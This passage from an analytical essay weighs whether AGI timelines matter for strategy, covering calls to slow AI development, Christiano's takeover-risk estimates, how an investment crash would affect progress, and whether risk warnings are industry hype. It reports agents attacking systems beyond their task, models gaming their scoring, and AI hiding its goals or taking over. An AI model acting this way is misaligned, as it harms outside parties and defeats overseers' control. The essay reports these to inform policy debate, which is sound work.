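The researcher Carl Shulman replied that forecasts matter a lot for very expensive projects. Suppose a programme would be worth $10 billion if AGI arrived within ten years and nothing otherwise. If the chance of AGI by then is 10%, the programme is worth $1 billion, and if it is 20%, $2 billion, so whether it is worth paying $1.5 billion for depends on the forecast. Shulman's examples included funding a preferred AI lab, chip production and American political campaigns, any of which could absorb billions of dollars a year. Donors also have to compare AI projects with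 others, such as better protective equipment against pandemics. Brundage conceded that funding a lab or computing power could be more sensitive to timelines than his policy examples, and said he would mention this prominently if he rewrote the post.

Another commenter, who largely agreed with Brundage, thought it useful to know whether the chance of AGI by 2100 was 1% or more than 10%, but cared much less whether the chance by 2050 was one third or two thirds. Someone then asked about the difference between a 50% chance by 2050 and a 50% chance by 2027, which is close to the difference between Forethought's longest and shortest scenarios. Brundage's argument is much weaker in that case.

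In *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (2022), John Wentworth estimated that implementing, testing and deploying the best alignment idea available at any given time would take at most about 18 months. If AGI is further away than that, he argued, researchers should be looking for better ideas, whether they have 10 years or 100. For recruitment he set the threshold at about five years, because a brilliant beginner may need three to five years of study before making important progress.

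Daniel Paleka objected in the comments that dates help predict what the first dangerous systems will look like. If AGI comes within ten years, he argued, it will probably resemble current models, but methods for understanding those models might fail completely on a later design. Wentworth agreed that the design mattered, and suggested studying that question directly instead of estimating dates. He was less impressed by Shulman's example of buying up all the advanced chips, because he expected manufacturers to raise production within about two years. The plan would therefore make sense only if AGI were very close.

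Wentworth's rule may be sound, but applying it in 2026 leads to a different conclusion. In 2022, he noted that most people who estimated timelines were very confident that AI would not take off within 18 months. Ord's estimate of a one-in-five chance within five years is already high enough to affect recruitment, and some prominent researchers now think 18 months may be too long to wait.

### Slowing the frontier

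In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI developers, including his own company, to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and possibly cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, reported for the Associated Press that there is no widely accepted estimate of how soon AI might cause a catastrophe.

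Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with employee-like access, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek a global agreement. Anthropic immediately committed to the first proposal. Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He believed that an extra year or two to study the models of 2026 could greatly reduce the risk.

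If the danger Amodei described were ten years further off, there would still be a case for evaluators, since AI agents have already broken into other organisations' systems and somebody should check that companies keep their safety promises. A global agreement would still be useful, and diplomats would have more time to negotiate it. The case for slowing down immediately would be much weaker, because developers would get at least five times the extra time he hoped for without slowing down, and a slowdown would postpone the medical advances he expects from AI.

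A limit on the speed of AI development doesn't have to depend on a date. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejected a complete pause but proposed a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve its future models. A legislature could pass such a rule now, and it would apply whenever the models arrived.

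In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) welcomed the waiting period but estimated that it would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and they want a pause as soon as possible. An extra decade would weaken their case for stopping now much less than it would weaken Amodei's, because on their view researchers might need most of that decade.

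### Christiano's three-year warning

Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, said in a lecture in Toronto in November that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". According to *Driverless* (Wells 2026), he put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, and added that much of the risk lies further out. In an interview published a week later (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he said the risk of takeover in the next year alone was closer to 10% than to 1%. He also said there was perhaps a one-third chance that developers would build superintelligence within the year if they did not slow down.

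As Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Christiano's most urgent demand is that AI companies stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their work on algorithms. If a company later slowed down for safety, a rival with stolen methods could race ahead. He thought fixing security would take months, possibly 6 to 12, and admitted that few people share his view.

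This demand depends more on a near date than anything Amodei proposed does. If superintelligence is a year away and better security takes a year, companies can't safely leave security until later. If superintelligence is eleven years away, they could fix security in the first year while continuing their research, and have ten years left. They would still need to fix it, since intruders have already got in. Thieves could take methods during that first year, but those methods would probably be out of date by the time stolen methods were most dangerous.

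Christiano's reasons for expecting trouble don't include a date. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes Christiano's concern that models trained to get high scores are learning to game the scoring. He also told Patel that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. A ten-year delay would give researchers time to look for better approaches, but it wouldn't by itself improve the current ones.

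## Would a fall in AI investment reduce the risk?

A market crash could give researchers the extra time Amodei wants, even if no company agreed to slow down. The incentive premise would probably still hold after a crash, but how fast people can build advanced AI depends on funding, much of which comes from investors who expect a profit.

### From expected profit to shorter testing

Technology companies and their investors buy chips because they expect AI to earn money. Developers use the chips to train models, serve customers and test new methods. Better models attract more customers, which helps persuade investors to pay for more chips. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, investors are likely to increase spending in steps, waiting to see what one generation of products earns before they pay for a much larger one. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*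 projects that computing power will keep growing at its current rate until 2030, but lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons it might not.

Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, reports that five companies (Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) spent over $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, up from roughly $97 billion five years earlier. Projections for 2026 exceed $800 billion, which for the first time is more cash than their operations bring in. They increasingly rely on loans, leases and outside investors for the rest.

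Competition for the same profit also gives companies a reason to cut testing short. If a company takes in $50 billion a year and a new model would raise that by 10%, spending 90 more days on tests would cost it about $1.2 billion in sales, and a rival may win over some of its customers in the meantime. *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reported Stuart Russell's warning that this race could risk human extinction.

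A crash would leave less profit to compete for, which might make companies more patient. But a company that is running out of cash has a stronger reason to release its next model early, and safety testing is easy to cut because it brings in no direct revenue. So a crash could make AI development both slower and more careless. It could also intensify the rivalry between countries. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that China could benefit in the long term from an American crash. If the US government feared this, it might replace some of the lost investment with public money.

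### How much progress comes from computing power

AI improves because developers use more computing power (compute) and because they find better methods and data. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5 times a year since 2010. The effect of better methods and data is much harder to measure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that they cut the compute needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of 10 each year. The 80% range is 2 to 50, and the author says his best guess could change from day to day.

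Together, these figures imply that training becomes about 45 times more effective each year. Because the two factors multiply, their shares of progress depend on their logarithms, which are 0.65 for compute (a factor of 4.5) and 1 for better methods and data (a factor of 10). Compute therefore accounts for about 40% of progress, and methods and data for about 60%. If the factor for methods and data is only 2, compute's share rises to 68%, and if it is 50, compute's share falls to 28%. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* lists older estimates that attribute 35% or about 50% of progress to software, which would also put compute's share within this range.

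Now suppose that investment slows and the growth rate of compute halves, so that each doubling takes twice as long. Compute in the largest training runs would then grow by a factor of 2.1 a year instead of 4.5. If methods and data kept improving as before, AI would progress at about 80% of its former speed, and ten years of progress would take twelve and a half. (Halving the growth of spending would have a slightly smaller effect, because chips also get cheaper.)

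If AI investment fell, methods would probably improve more slowly, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Some methods also work much better at large scale. Epoch AI describes an experiment from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that compared a modern transformer with the LSTM, an older kind of network. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. Much of the progress that seems to come from new ideas may therefore come from using a few old ones at larger scale, and that progress would slow if training runs grew more slowly. However, the experiment's runs were far smaller than those used to train real models, and it didn't test the effect of better data, which may explain a large part of recent progress.

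Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, go further and assume that progress in methods depends entirely on compute. They measure ability by the length of software task that an AI agent can complete half the time, where length means how long the task takes a person. Between 2019 and 2025 this length doubled about every seven months, while compute also grew at a steady rate. In their model,

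growth rate of *Y* = *c* × growth rate of *C*

where *Y* is the length of task, *C* is the compute that a developer spends on research and training, and *c* is a constant that they estimate from past growth. If the growth rate of compute halves, the length of task will double every fourteen months instead of every seven.

To check their model, Whitfill and colleagues looked at two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in compute but share the same methods. Task length rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, as their model predicts, but levelled off a little among the largest models. They don't consider evidence from two families decisive.

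The answer to what a slowdown would do therefore depends mostly on how far better methods rely on compute. With Epoch AI's best guess of a factor of 10, halving the growth of compute has these effects:

| How far better methods depend on compute | Speed of progress | Time needed for ten years of progress at the old speed |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 80% | 12.5 years |
| Half of their growth depends on it | 65% | about 15 years |
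| Entirely | 50% | 20 years |

The middle row seems the most plausible, but nobody has measured the dependence well. All three rows could also underestimate the pace of AI progress. Whitfill and colleagues assume that AI systems cannot improve their own methods fast enough to keep accelerating without more chips. Amodei believes that AI has already begun to speed up the work of improving those methods. Epoch AI thinks a shortage of compute would probably prevent a runaway acceleration, but is far from sure.

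*We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025) reports that in December 2025 Russell put the chance that the AI bubble would burst at 75%. He hoped this would bring "a decade of respite" in which to redirect the technology. For AI that would otherwise be ten years away, the table shows a delay that long only in its bottom row, while the top row shows a delay of two and a half years.

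The length of the delay also depends on when the crash comes. Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's spending plans, under which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. In that projection, agents that complete month-long tasks half the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and agents that complete them 80% of the time arrive seven years later than on the old trend. The more reliable agents are delayed longer because more of the progress needed to build them happens after the slowdown begins. So a crash shortly before AI reached a dangerous level would delay it very little. *Slowdown After 2028* describes a much longer delay, in which about as much progress as AI made in the six years or so after ChatGPT takes another 20 to 25 years, because compute grows three to four times more slowly and developers have run out of human writing to train on.

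All of these estimates assume that growth stays slow, and a single sharp cut would matter much less. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's compute was growing by a factor of 2.2 a year. If the company lost half its chips overnight and then resumed that rate of growth, it would be back where it started in about eleven months. A real crash wouldn't take away the chips. If the five companies in Van Nieuwerburgh's figures halved their spending, they would still be spending about as much as in 2025 and adding to the data centres they already have.

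### Why prices can fall while AI improves

In 2024 the writer Benjamin Todd estimated that a 50% fall in AI stocks might lengthen his timeline to transformative AI by a couple of years. He did not expect it to change his view of how many resources AI safety should get by much. This was a guess, but it is consistent with the arithmetic above for a slump that lasts several years and then ends.

One of Todd's readers objected that AI is unusually sensitive to investment, because its progress comes from exponential growth in compute and in the number of researchers, and a crash could stop both. Todd agreed that a large and lasting fall in spending on compute would slow AI a lot. But he pointed out that share prices can crash without spending falling much, because the biggest technology companies have steady revenue from other businesses. Developers would also keep receiving chips and data centres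 they had already paid for, so a cut might take a couple of years to have any effect, and new advances could bring investors back before then. Todd conceded that his point about steady revenue had become weaker since 2024, because companies now borrow much more of the money they invest, and Van Nieuwerburgh's figures for 2026 weaken it further.

Share prices and AI progress moved in opposite directions in 2022. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, lost about 60% of its market value at one point that year. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in the same year and released ChatGPT at the end of it.

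Leicht explains in *Bubble Politics* why this can happen. Investors can't buy a stake in AI being important in general. They have to buy something narrower, such as chips, data centres or shares in a particular company, and each of these pays off only in some of the futures in which AI is important. Some investors are betting that a few countries will run AI for the whole world, while others expect every country to want its own data centres. Some expect model developers to keep most of the profit, while others expect it to go to companies that build products on top of the models. As it becomes clearer which future is coming, some investors will lose heavily even if AI advances as fast as anyone predicted, and their losses may frighten the rest.

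Leicht, writing shortly after GPT-5's release in 2025, expected the leading developers to survive a crash with lower valuations, less compute and somewhat fewer staff. His reasons were that many of their researchers cared more about the mission than the money, and that investors had already committed most of the funding for the next few years of data centres. The first reason directly supports the incentive premise, since these researchers would keep trying to build AGI on a smaller budget. The second is less secure than it was, because the commitments depend on the finances of the companies that made them.

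The leading developers might gain from other companies' losses. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If the total had stopped growing then, the three developers could in principle still have tripled their use by taking over chips that other companies no longer wanted.

The best-known precedent is the dot-com crash. *Is the AI industry in a bubble* quotes an analyst who estimated that the Nasdaq, an index full of technology shares, fell by around 70% between the height of the boom in 2000 and 2009. Over the same period, the number of people using the internet roughly quadrupled, and Facebook, YouTube and the iPhone appeared. Investors in 2000 were right that the internet would be important, but they misjudged which companies would profit from it and how soon.

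A crash could do more damage to AI than it did to the internet. The boom of the 1990s left behind fibre-optic cables that stayed useful for decades, whereas about two thirds of the cost of an AI data centre is computing equipment, which soon goes out of date. Spreading an existing technology to more people is also easier than continuing to improve it when each improvement has needed more compute than the last. The AI boom of the 1980s is a worse precedent for investors. Russell recalls in The Decoder's *Warnings about runaway expectations are growing louder throughout the AI industry* that it collapsed because the systems "were not making any money", and warns that investors could pull out just as quickly this time.

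### The finances in late 2026

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, notes that this was roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's target. Annualised revenue is projected from a shorter period, such as a month, so it can exceed what a company earns in a year. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, gives OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss as $13.5 billion. The Next Web reported an adjusted loss of $10.9 billion, which leaves out some costs.

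OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year and is struggling to raise another $20 billion. But according to Forlini's source, it has $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough to last nearly three years at that rate. Nvidia's shares fell 8% when the news about OpenAI's revenue came out on 4 December, though investors were also reacting to a Senate hearing with Nvidia's chief executive the day before.

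These figures don't yet amount to a crash in AI investment. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its November IPO at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and its shares have since risen 45%. Google is also gaining customers with its latest model. So far, money and customers seem to be moving between developers more than leaving the industry, which does little to slow the technology or reduce competition to build it.

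If *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) is right, a crash would probably do only modest damage to the wider economy. The economist Jason Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate how much the boom has added to output. He estimates that building data centres has raised US output by only about 0.3%, because the United States imports most of the equipment. The accompanying rise in share prices brings the total to about 0.6%. A bust would roughly reverse these gains, faster than they built up. Furman stresses that the estimates come from a single model, and they leave out any productivity gains from AI.

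A financial crisis would be more serious. Transformer's *Nine AI predictions for 2026* warned that technology companies had moved more than $120 billion of data centre spending off their balance sheets, and that lenders had begun selling the debt to others, including pension funds. The size of the damage affects how long any delay would last. Investors could return to AI within a year or two of a mild downturn, but a banking crisis might keep them away for much longer.

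### What a crash would be evidence of

Sceptics about current methods can object that all this treats a crash only as a shortage of money. If investors leave because the products disappointed them, the crash is also evidence that language models won't lead to AGI. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* counts this as the biggest benefit of a burst bubble, because people would have more time to prepare. But such a crash would help show that the near-term danger had always been smaller than people feared, rather than reduce it.

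How strong this evidence is depends on what caused the crash. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that language models will lead to AGI. They also think the chance that disappointing products will cause a crash is 20% if language models will lead to AGI, and 60% if they won't. After such a crash, they should lower their 50% to 25%. But if the cause was a rise in interest rates, which is about equally likely either way, they should stay at about 50%.

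Higher interest rates could plausibly cause a fall in AI investment. Furman notes that the AI boom pushes rates up by adding to demand in an economy that already has full employment and too much inflation. Debt could also cause a fall, now that companies borrow to build. Either kind of crash might slow AI considerably by cutting developers' funding, but it would provide almost no evidence about what their methods can achieve. If capability had stalled instead, more money would do little to restore progress.

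People can usually tell these cases apart by looking at the models as well as the share prices. If AI agents keep completing longer tasks while share prices fall, the problem is probably financial. If the models stop improving even though developers still have plenty of chips, the sceptics have a much stronger argument. The evidence from OpenAI's autumn is mixed. GPT-6.2 disappointed customers, but one tester who "genuinely hated" parts of it thought it was superb at operating a computer. OpenAI's rivals were growing, so its flat sales are weak evidence that language models have reached their limit.

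However, if record spending is a sign of "something real", as Platformer argued, then people who expect AGI soon have to treat a collapse in spending as some evidence against their view. How much it should change their view depends on how likely they thought a collapse was. Russell thought a crash three times as likely as no crash. Suppose a crash would lower his probability of AGI by 2040 by 5 percentage points. To be consistent, he would have to raise it by 15 points if no crash came. Someone who had been sure that the boom would continue would have to change their mind much more after a crash than he would.

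Even strong evidence that language models won't lead to AGI wouldn't remove the incentive to build it, since the first company to succeed with another method could still expect enormous profits. Jasper Jackson, Transformer's managing editor, thought the most plausible alternative was a "world model", a system with an internal picture of how its surroundings behave. If developers had to start again with such a system, safety researchers would probably gain years, but much of what they had learned about controlling language models might no longer apply.

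## Are the warnings a product of the industry that profits from AI?

Some of the loudest warnings about AI come from people who expect to earn a lot from it. Many commentators conclude that the warnings are advertising. If so, people could forget them once the boom ends. One way to test this is to look for the same warnings at times when hardly anybody had AI to sell.

### Warnings from before the boom

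In a 1951 lecture in Manchester, Alan Turing argued that once machines began to think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". He reasoned that they wouldn't die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so people should expect them to take control at some stage. At the time, only a handful of computers existed, and the field of AI did not yet have a name.

In 1960 Norbert Wiener warned about machines with the wrong purpose, and he also worried that a machine might act so fast that people would not realise they needed to stop it until it was too late. Five years later I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codes, described an ultraintelligent machine that far surpassed every human at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an intelligence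 explosion. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Neither Wiener nor Good had an AI company, but both were writing during an early wave of enthusiasm for AI, so they are imperfect examples. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, is a better example. In 1993, during the second AI winter, he argued that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that human extinction was one possible result.

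In 2008, a few years before the present boom, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro published *The Basic AI Drives*, an early statement of the argument that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay switched on, acquire resources and protect that goal from changes. He argued that without special precautions, even a robot built only to win at chess would break into other computers to copy itself. Omohundro ran a small AI company, but there was little market for its warnings.

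Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the argument famous. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, argued that high intelligence can go with almost any goal, and that a dangerous system might behave well to hide its goals until it was strong enough to pursue them. The boom was starting by then, and Google had bought the AI company DeepMind that January.

So the argument did not start with the boom. It could still be wrong, and money may explain why so many people have heard of it. Scherer points out that the billionaire Peter Thiel was an early funder of Eliezer Yudkowsky's think tank. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* adds that Elon Musk backed the nonprofit behind a 2023 open letter calling for a halt to AI development, and that the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried was a major funder of effective altruism.

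The market also affected who was willing to speculate in public. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) notes that the AI winters gave researchers a reputation for overpromising, and that academics afterwards preferred rigorous results to predictions. Their silence in those years is therefore weak evidence that they were unworried.

### The charge against the industry

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," he added. He thought executives, if anything, toned down their fears for the press.

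Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that this was "not unreasonable". Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano also saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon.

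The science writer Philip Ball thought it odd that a junior researcher's resignation caused such alarm when the claims were years old. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published that October, he argued that the AI industry had imposed the story. Novels and films had prepared the public for intelligent machines, and journalists and politicians had little practice in criticising technologists. In his account, companies took advantage of both by promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else could understand, and the danger of those inventions became further proof of the men's brilliance. Ball objects less to anyone's probability estimates than to the assumption that the people who build AI must know best what it will do to the world.

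The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, makes a similar charge about AGI, which it calls "the argument to end all other arguments". If AGI will solve everything, any expense or harm involved in building it can seem justified. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, defended data centres' energy use by arguing that people were not organised to solve climate change anyway and that AI had a better chance. The promise of AGI also keeps investors paying for computing power on a scale that only a few companies can manage. In the institute's view, talk of existential risk often has the same effect, because it too makes flawed systems seem all-powerful and encourages Americans to think they must build them before China does.

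The historian of technology Lee Vinsel uses the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a seller's claims and presents them as threats. If a company boasts that its software will replace every office worker, a campaigner who warns of mass unemployment is helping to advertise the software. Scherer cites a good example, a report in which Senator Bernie Sanders, a critic of Silicon Valley, warned that AI could replace up to 97 million jobs in ten years. The main source for this figure was ChatGPT, which the senator's staff had asked to analyse job descriptions.

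Gary Marcus blames the people who warned that AGI was near for helping the AI companies they wanted to slow down. In April 2026, he wrote in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that they had given those companies "essentially free publicity" and helped persuade the White House that language models were vital to the nation's survival. He suspects this is partly why Pete Hegseth, who runs the US military, was so aggressive when Dario Amodei refused to let the military use Anthropic's models for mass surveillance or in drones without human control. Hegseth signed a contract with OpenAI instead.

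Marcus may be right about this, but governments can become obsessed with AI without hearing that it might kill everyone. The AI Now Institute itself describes how the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on AI and computing in the 1980s because it hoped for new weapons and feared Japanese competition. The programme failed. Marcus also objects more to the dates than to the danger. He wants society to work much harder on AI safety, and he thinks even 10 or 20 years would not be long to prepare.

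These critics claim that the warnings help the industry, whatever anybody intended, so their arguments don't depend on a conspiracy. Ball thinks the industry has come to believe its own myth, the AI Now Institute calls the effect of existential-risk arguments a coincidence, and Marcus thinks the warnings were mostly well meant.

### Do researchers outside the companies share the worry?

The best-known reply, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (October 2026) by the blogger Scott Alexander, addresses the cruder theory that the companies are lying. Alexander lists the usual versions, in which companies exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful, to distract people from present harms, or to get regulations that only big companies can satisfy. He calls them all "clearly false". His first piece of evidence is that experts with no stake in the companies are just as concerned as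 those inside them.

Alexander cites a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, reported in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The respondents had published at leading AI conferences or journals, and most were academics. Grace asked them in 2024 how likely AI was to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. He says over half answered at least 10%, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

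Worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. Grace addresses this in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, mostly using the 2023 survey, which had nearly the same design. For that survey, she wrote to about 20,000 researchers, and about 15% answered. In 2024 she wrote to tens of thousands and got 1,580 replies, which implies a response rate below 10%.

In 2023 the median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. This establishes only that about 1,400 of the 20,000 researchers contacted put the risk at 5% or more. Any broader conclusion assumes that the researchers who replied resemble those who didn't.

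Grace has fairly good evidence that the people who answered her survey represented AI researchers in general. Her invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. The median estimate of the risk of extinction was still 5% among people who had thought little, if at all, about the effects of machines smarter than humans. Academics and industry researchers each gave medians of at least 5%, which directly supports Alexander's point.

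Surveying people who respond to an open invitation can produce very different estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put nearly the same question to people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard. Their average answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers in 2023.

The meaning of the percentages is much less clear. Grace and her colleagues reported that in 2023 the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction varied between 38% and 51%, depending on how the question was worded. In a different study, people gave estimates nearly a million times lower after reading examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and answering in the form "1 in X". Grace doubts that this would happen with most people, but she accepts that the forecasts are unreliable. She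 also admits that many respondents may have been thinking of something other than literal extinction.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions never specified how AI would cause extinction, and that such vague notions serve as a "smokescreen" for more urgent problems. He has a point about the mechanism, because a researcher who answers 10% has given a number without an argument for it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety, so their worry, or lack of it, may not be well informed.

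However, the exact numbers hardly matter for Alexander's argument. He only needs to show that many researchers are worried without being paid to be, and the survey shows that.

Ball could reply that academics have absorbed the industry's story too, but two facts make this less likely. When Grace first ran the survey in 2016, six years before ChatGPT, the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was already 5%. Researchers also do not simply believe what companies tell them. The AI Now Institute cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, published in 2025, in which 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Many researchers apparently doubt the industry's claims but still think the technology could end in disaster.

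Alexander goes too far when he says that outsiders are just as concerned as insiders. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports on interviews held in 2025 with 25 leading figures from companies and universities. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. Twenty-five interviews are too few to establish the size of that difference, but they suggest that a person's employer is more closely tied to belief in explosive growth than to worry about AI in general.

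Alexander also points to people who gave up money to speak. Hinton left Google in 2023. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left in 2024, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares, and Coxon probably gave up millions too. Such sacrifices are good evidence of sincerity but weaker evidence of what most insiders think, because the most frightened people are the most likely to leave. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, isn't worried, and he runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Anyone who dismisses Amodei because of his shares should presumably distrust LeCun's reassurance too.

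### What company leaders said before they had companies

Alexander next argues that the leaders who warn about AI began doing so before they could profit from it. A 62-page transcript from October 2013 records Amodei discussing the risk of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others. At the time, Amodei had no job in technology, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. By 2017 he worked at OpenAI, and he told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He helped found OpenAI that December.

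Amodei's warnings were not obviously popular with his more commercial colleagues. In 2017 he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley suggested that AI companies might form a coalition to avoid a catastrophic race. Alexander quotes Hedley's recollection, from the New Yorker, that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to the question "So how do we raise more money?" Nothing in this account suggests that Brockman thought talk of catastrophe was good for fundraising.

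This makes it very unlikely that Amodei invented his fears to sell Claude. But it also suggests that the warnings helped create the industry. People who thought AI would be immensely powerful were more likely than others to start AI companies, and some of them hoped to build it more safely than their rivals. When OpenAI announced its founding in 2015, it said that the benefits of human-level AI and the damage it could do were both hard to imagine. The AI Now Institute argues that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to accelerate the industry.

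The leaders of AI companies may all be sincere, but if they have those jobs partly because they expected AI to become important, their agreement with one another is weaker evidence than it looks. Someone who thought in 2013 that AI would never amount to much would probably not be running an AI company in 2026.

### Would the warnings make sense as a plot?

Alexander's last argument is that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". The warning can frighten customers and give legislators a reason to intervene, while a company that wants to seem powerful can attract investors without those risks by promising to cure diseases. On the other hand, admitting a fault can make a seller seem more trustworthy, and admitting that a product may be too capable can also make it seem powerful.

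The suspicion about regulation is harder to dismiss. If the leading companies agreed to limit the rate of progress, as Amodei proposed in September 2026, they would also save some of the money they spend competing with one another. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is already making AI less transparent and concentrating it in fewer hands. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, called Amodei's proposals "relatively toothless" and saw no real sign that Anthropic was slowing down. These criticisms are in tension, since toothless rules would do little to keep out competitors. But a rule can both improve safety and benefit Anthropic, and legislators should check who would gain from the details.

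It is hard to explain as an industry plot the statement that the Center for AI Safety published on 18 November, shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public. The statement called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and its signers accused the company of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also objected that in February Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause on its own if necessary. According to The Next Web, the signers included Nobel and Turing prize winners. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

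In 2023 the same organisation had arranged a one-sentence statement on extinction risk, which Amodei signed. If the safety movement existed to promote AI companies, it would hardly have attacked one just before the largest sale in its history. However, not every signer was part of the movement. Some wanted faster development and may have objected more to Anthropic's alarmism than to its products.

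The statement didn't noticeably hurt the sale. This fits the view that investors don't mind warnings, or even like them, though investors may have been looking only at Anthropic's revenue. Alexander is probably right that nobody designed the warnings to make money, but Marcus and the AI Now Institute could still be right about the free publicity, even if every warning was honest.

### Do the warnings distract people from present harms?

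One supposed benefit to the industry, that warnings of catastrophe distract people from the harms AI is already causing, is easier to test. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). In three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, they showed people different news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its current harms (such as bias), or its benefits. Then they asked how worried people were about various dangers.

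Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Whatever they had read, participants were much more concerned about present harms than about extinction. So the simplest version of the distraction theory, that people have a fixed amount of worry and worrying about extinction leaves less for present harms, seems false.

But Hoes and Gilardi measured what people felt just after reading headlines. Newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time, so a hearing on superintelligence may well replace one on biased hiring software even if the public cares about both. Nobody has tested for that kind of displacement as directly.

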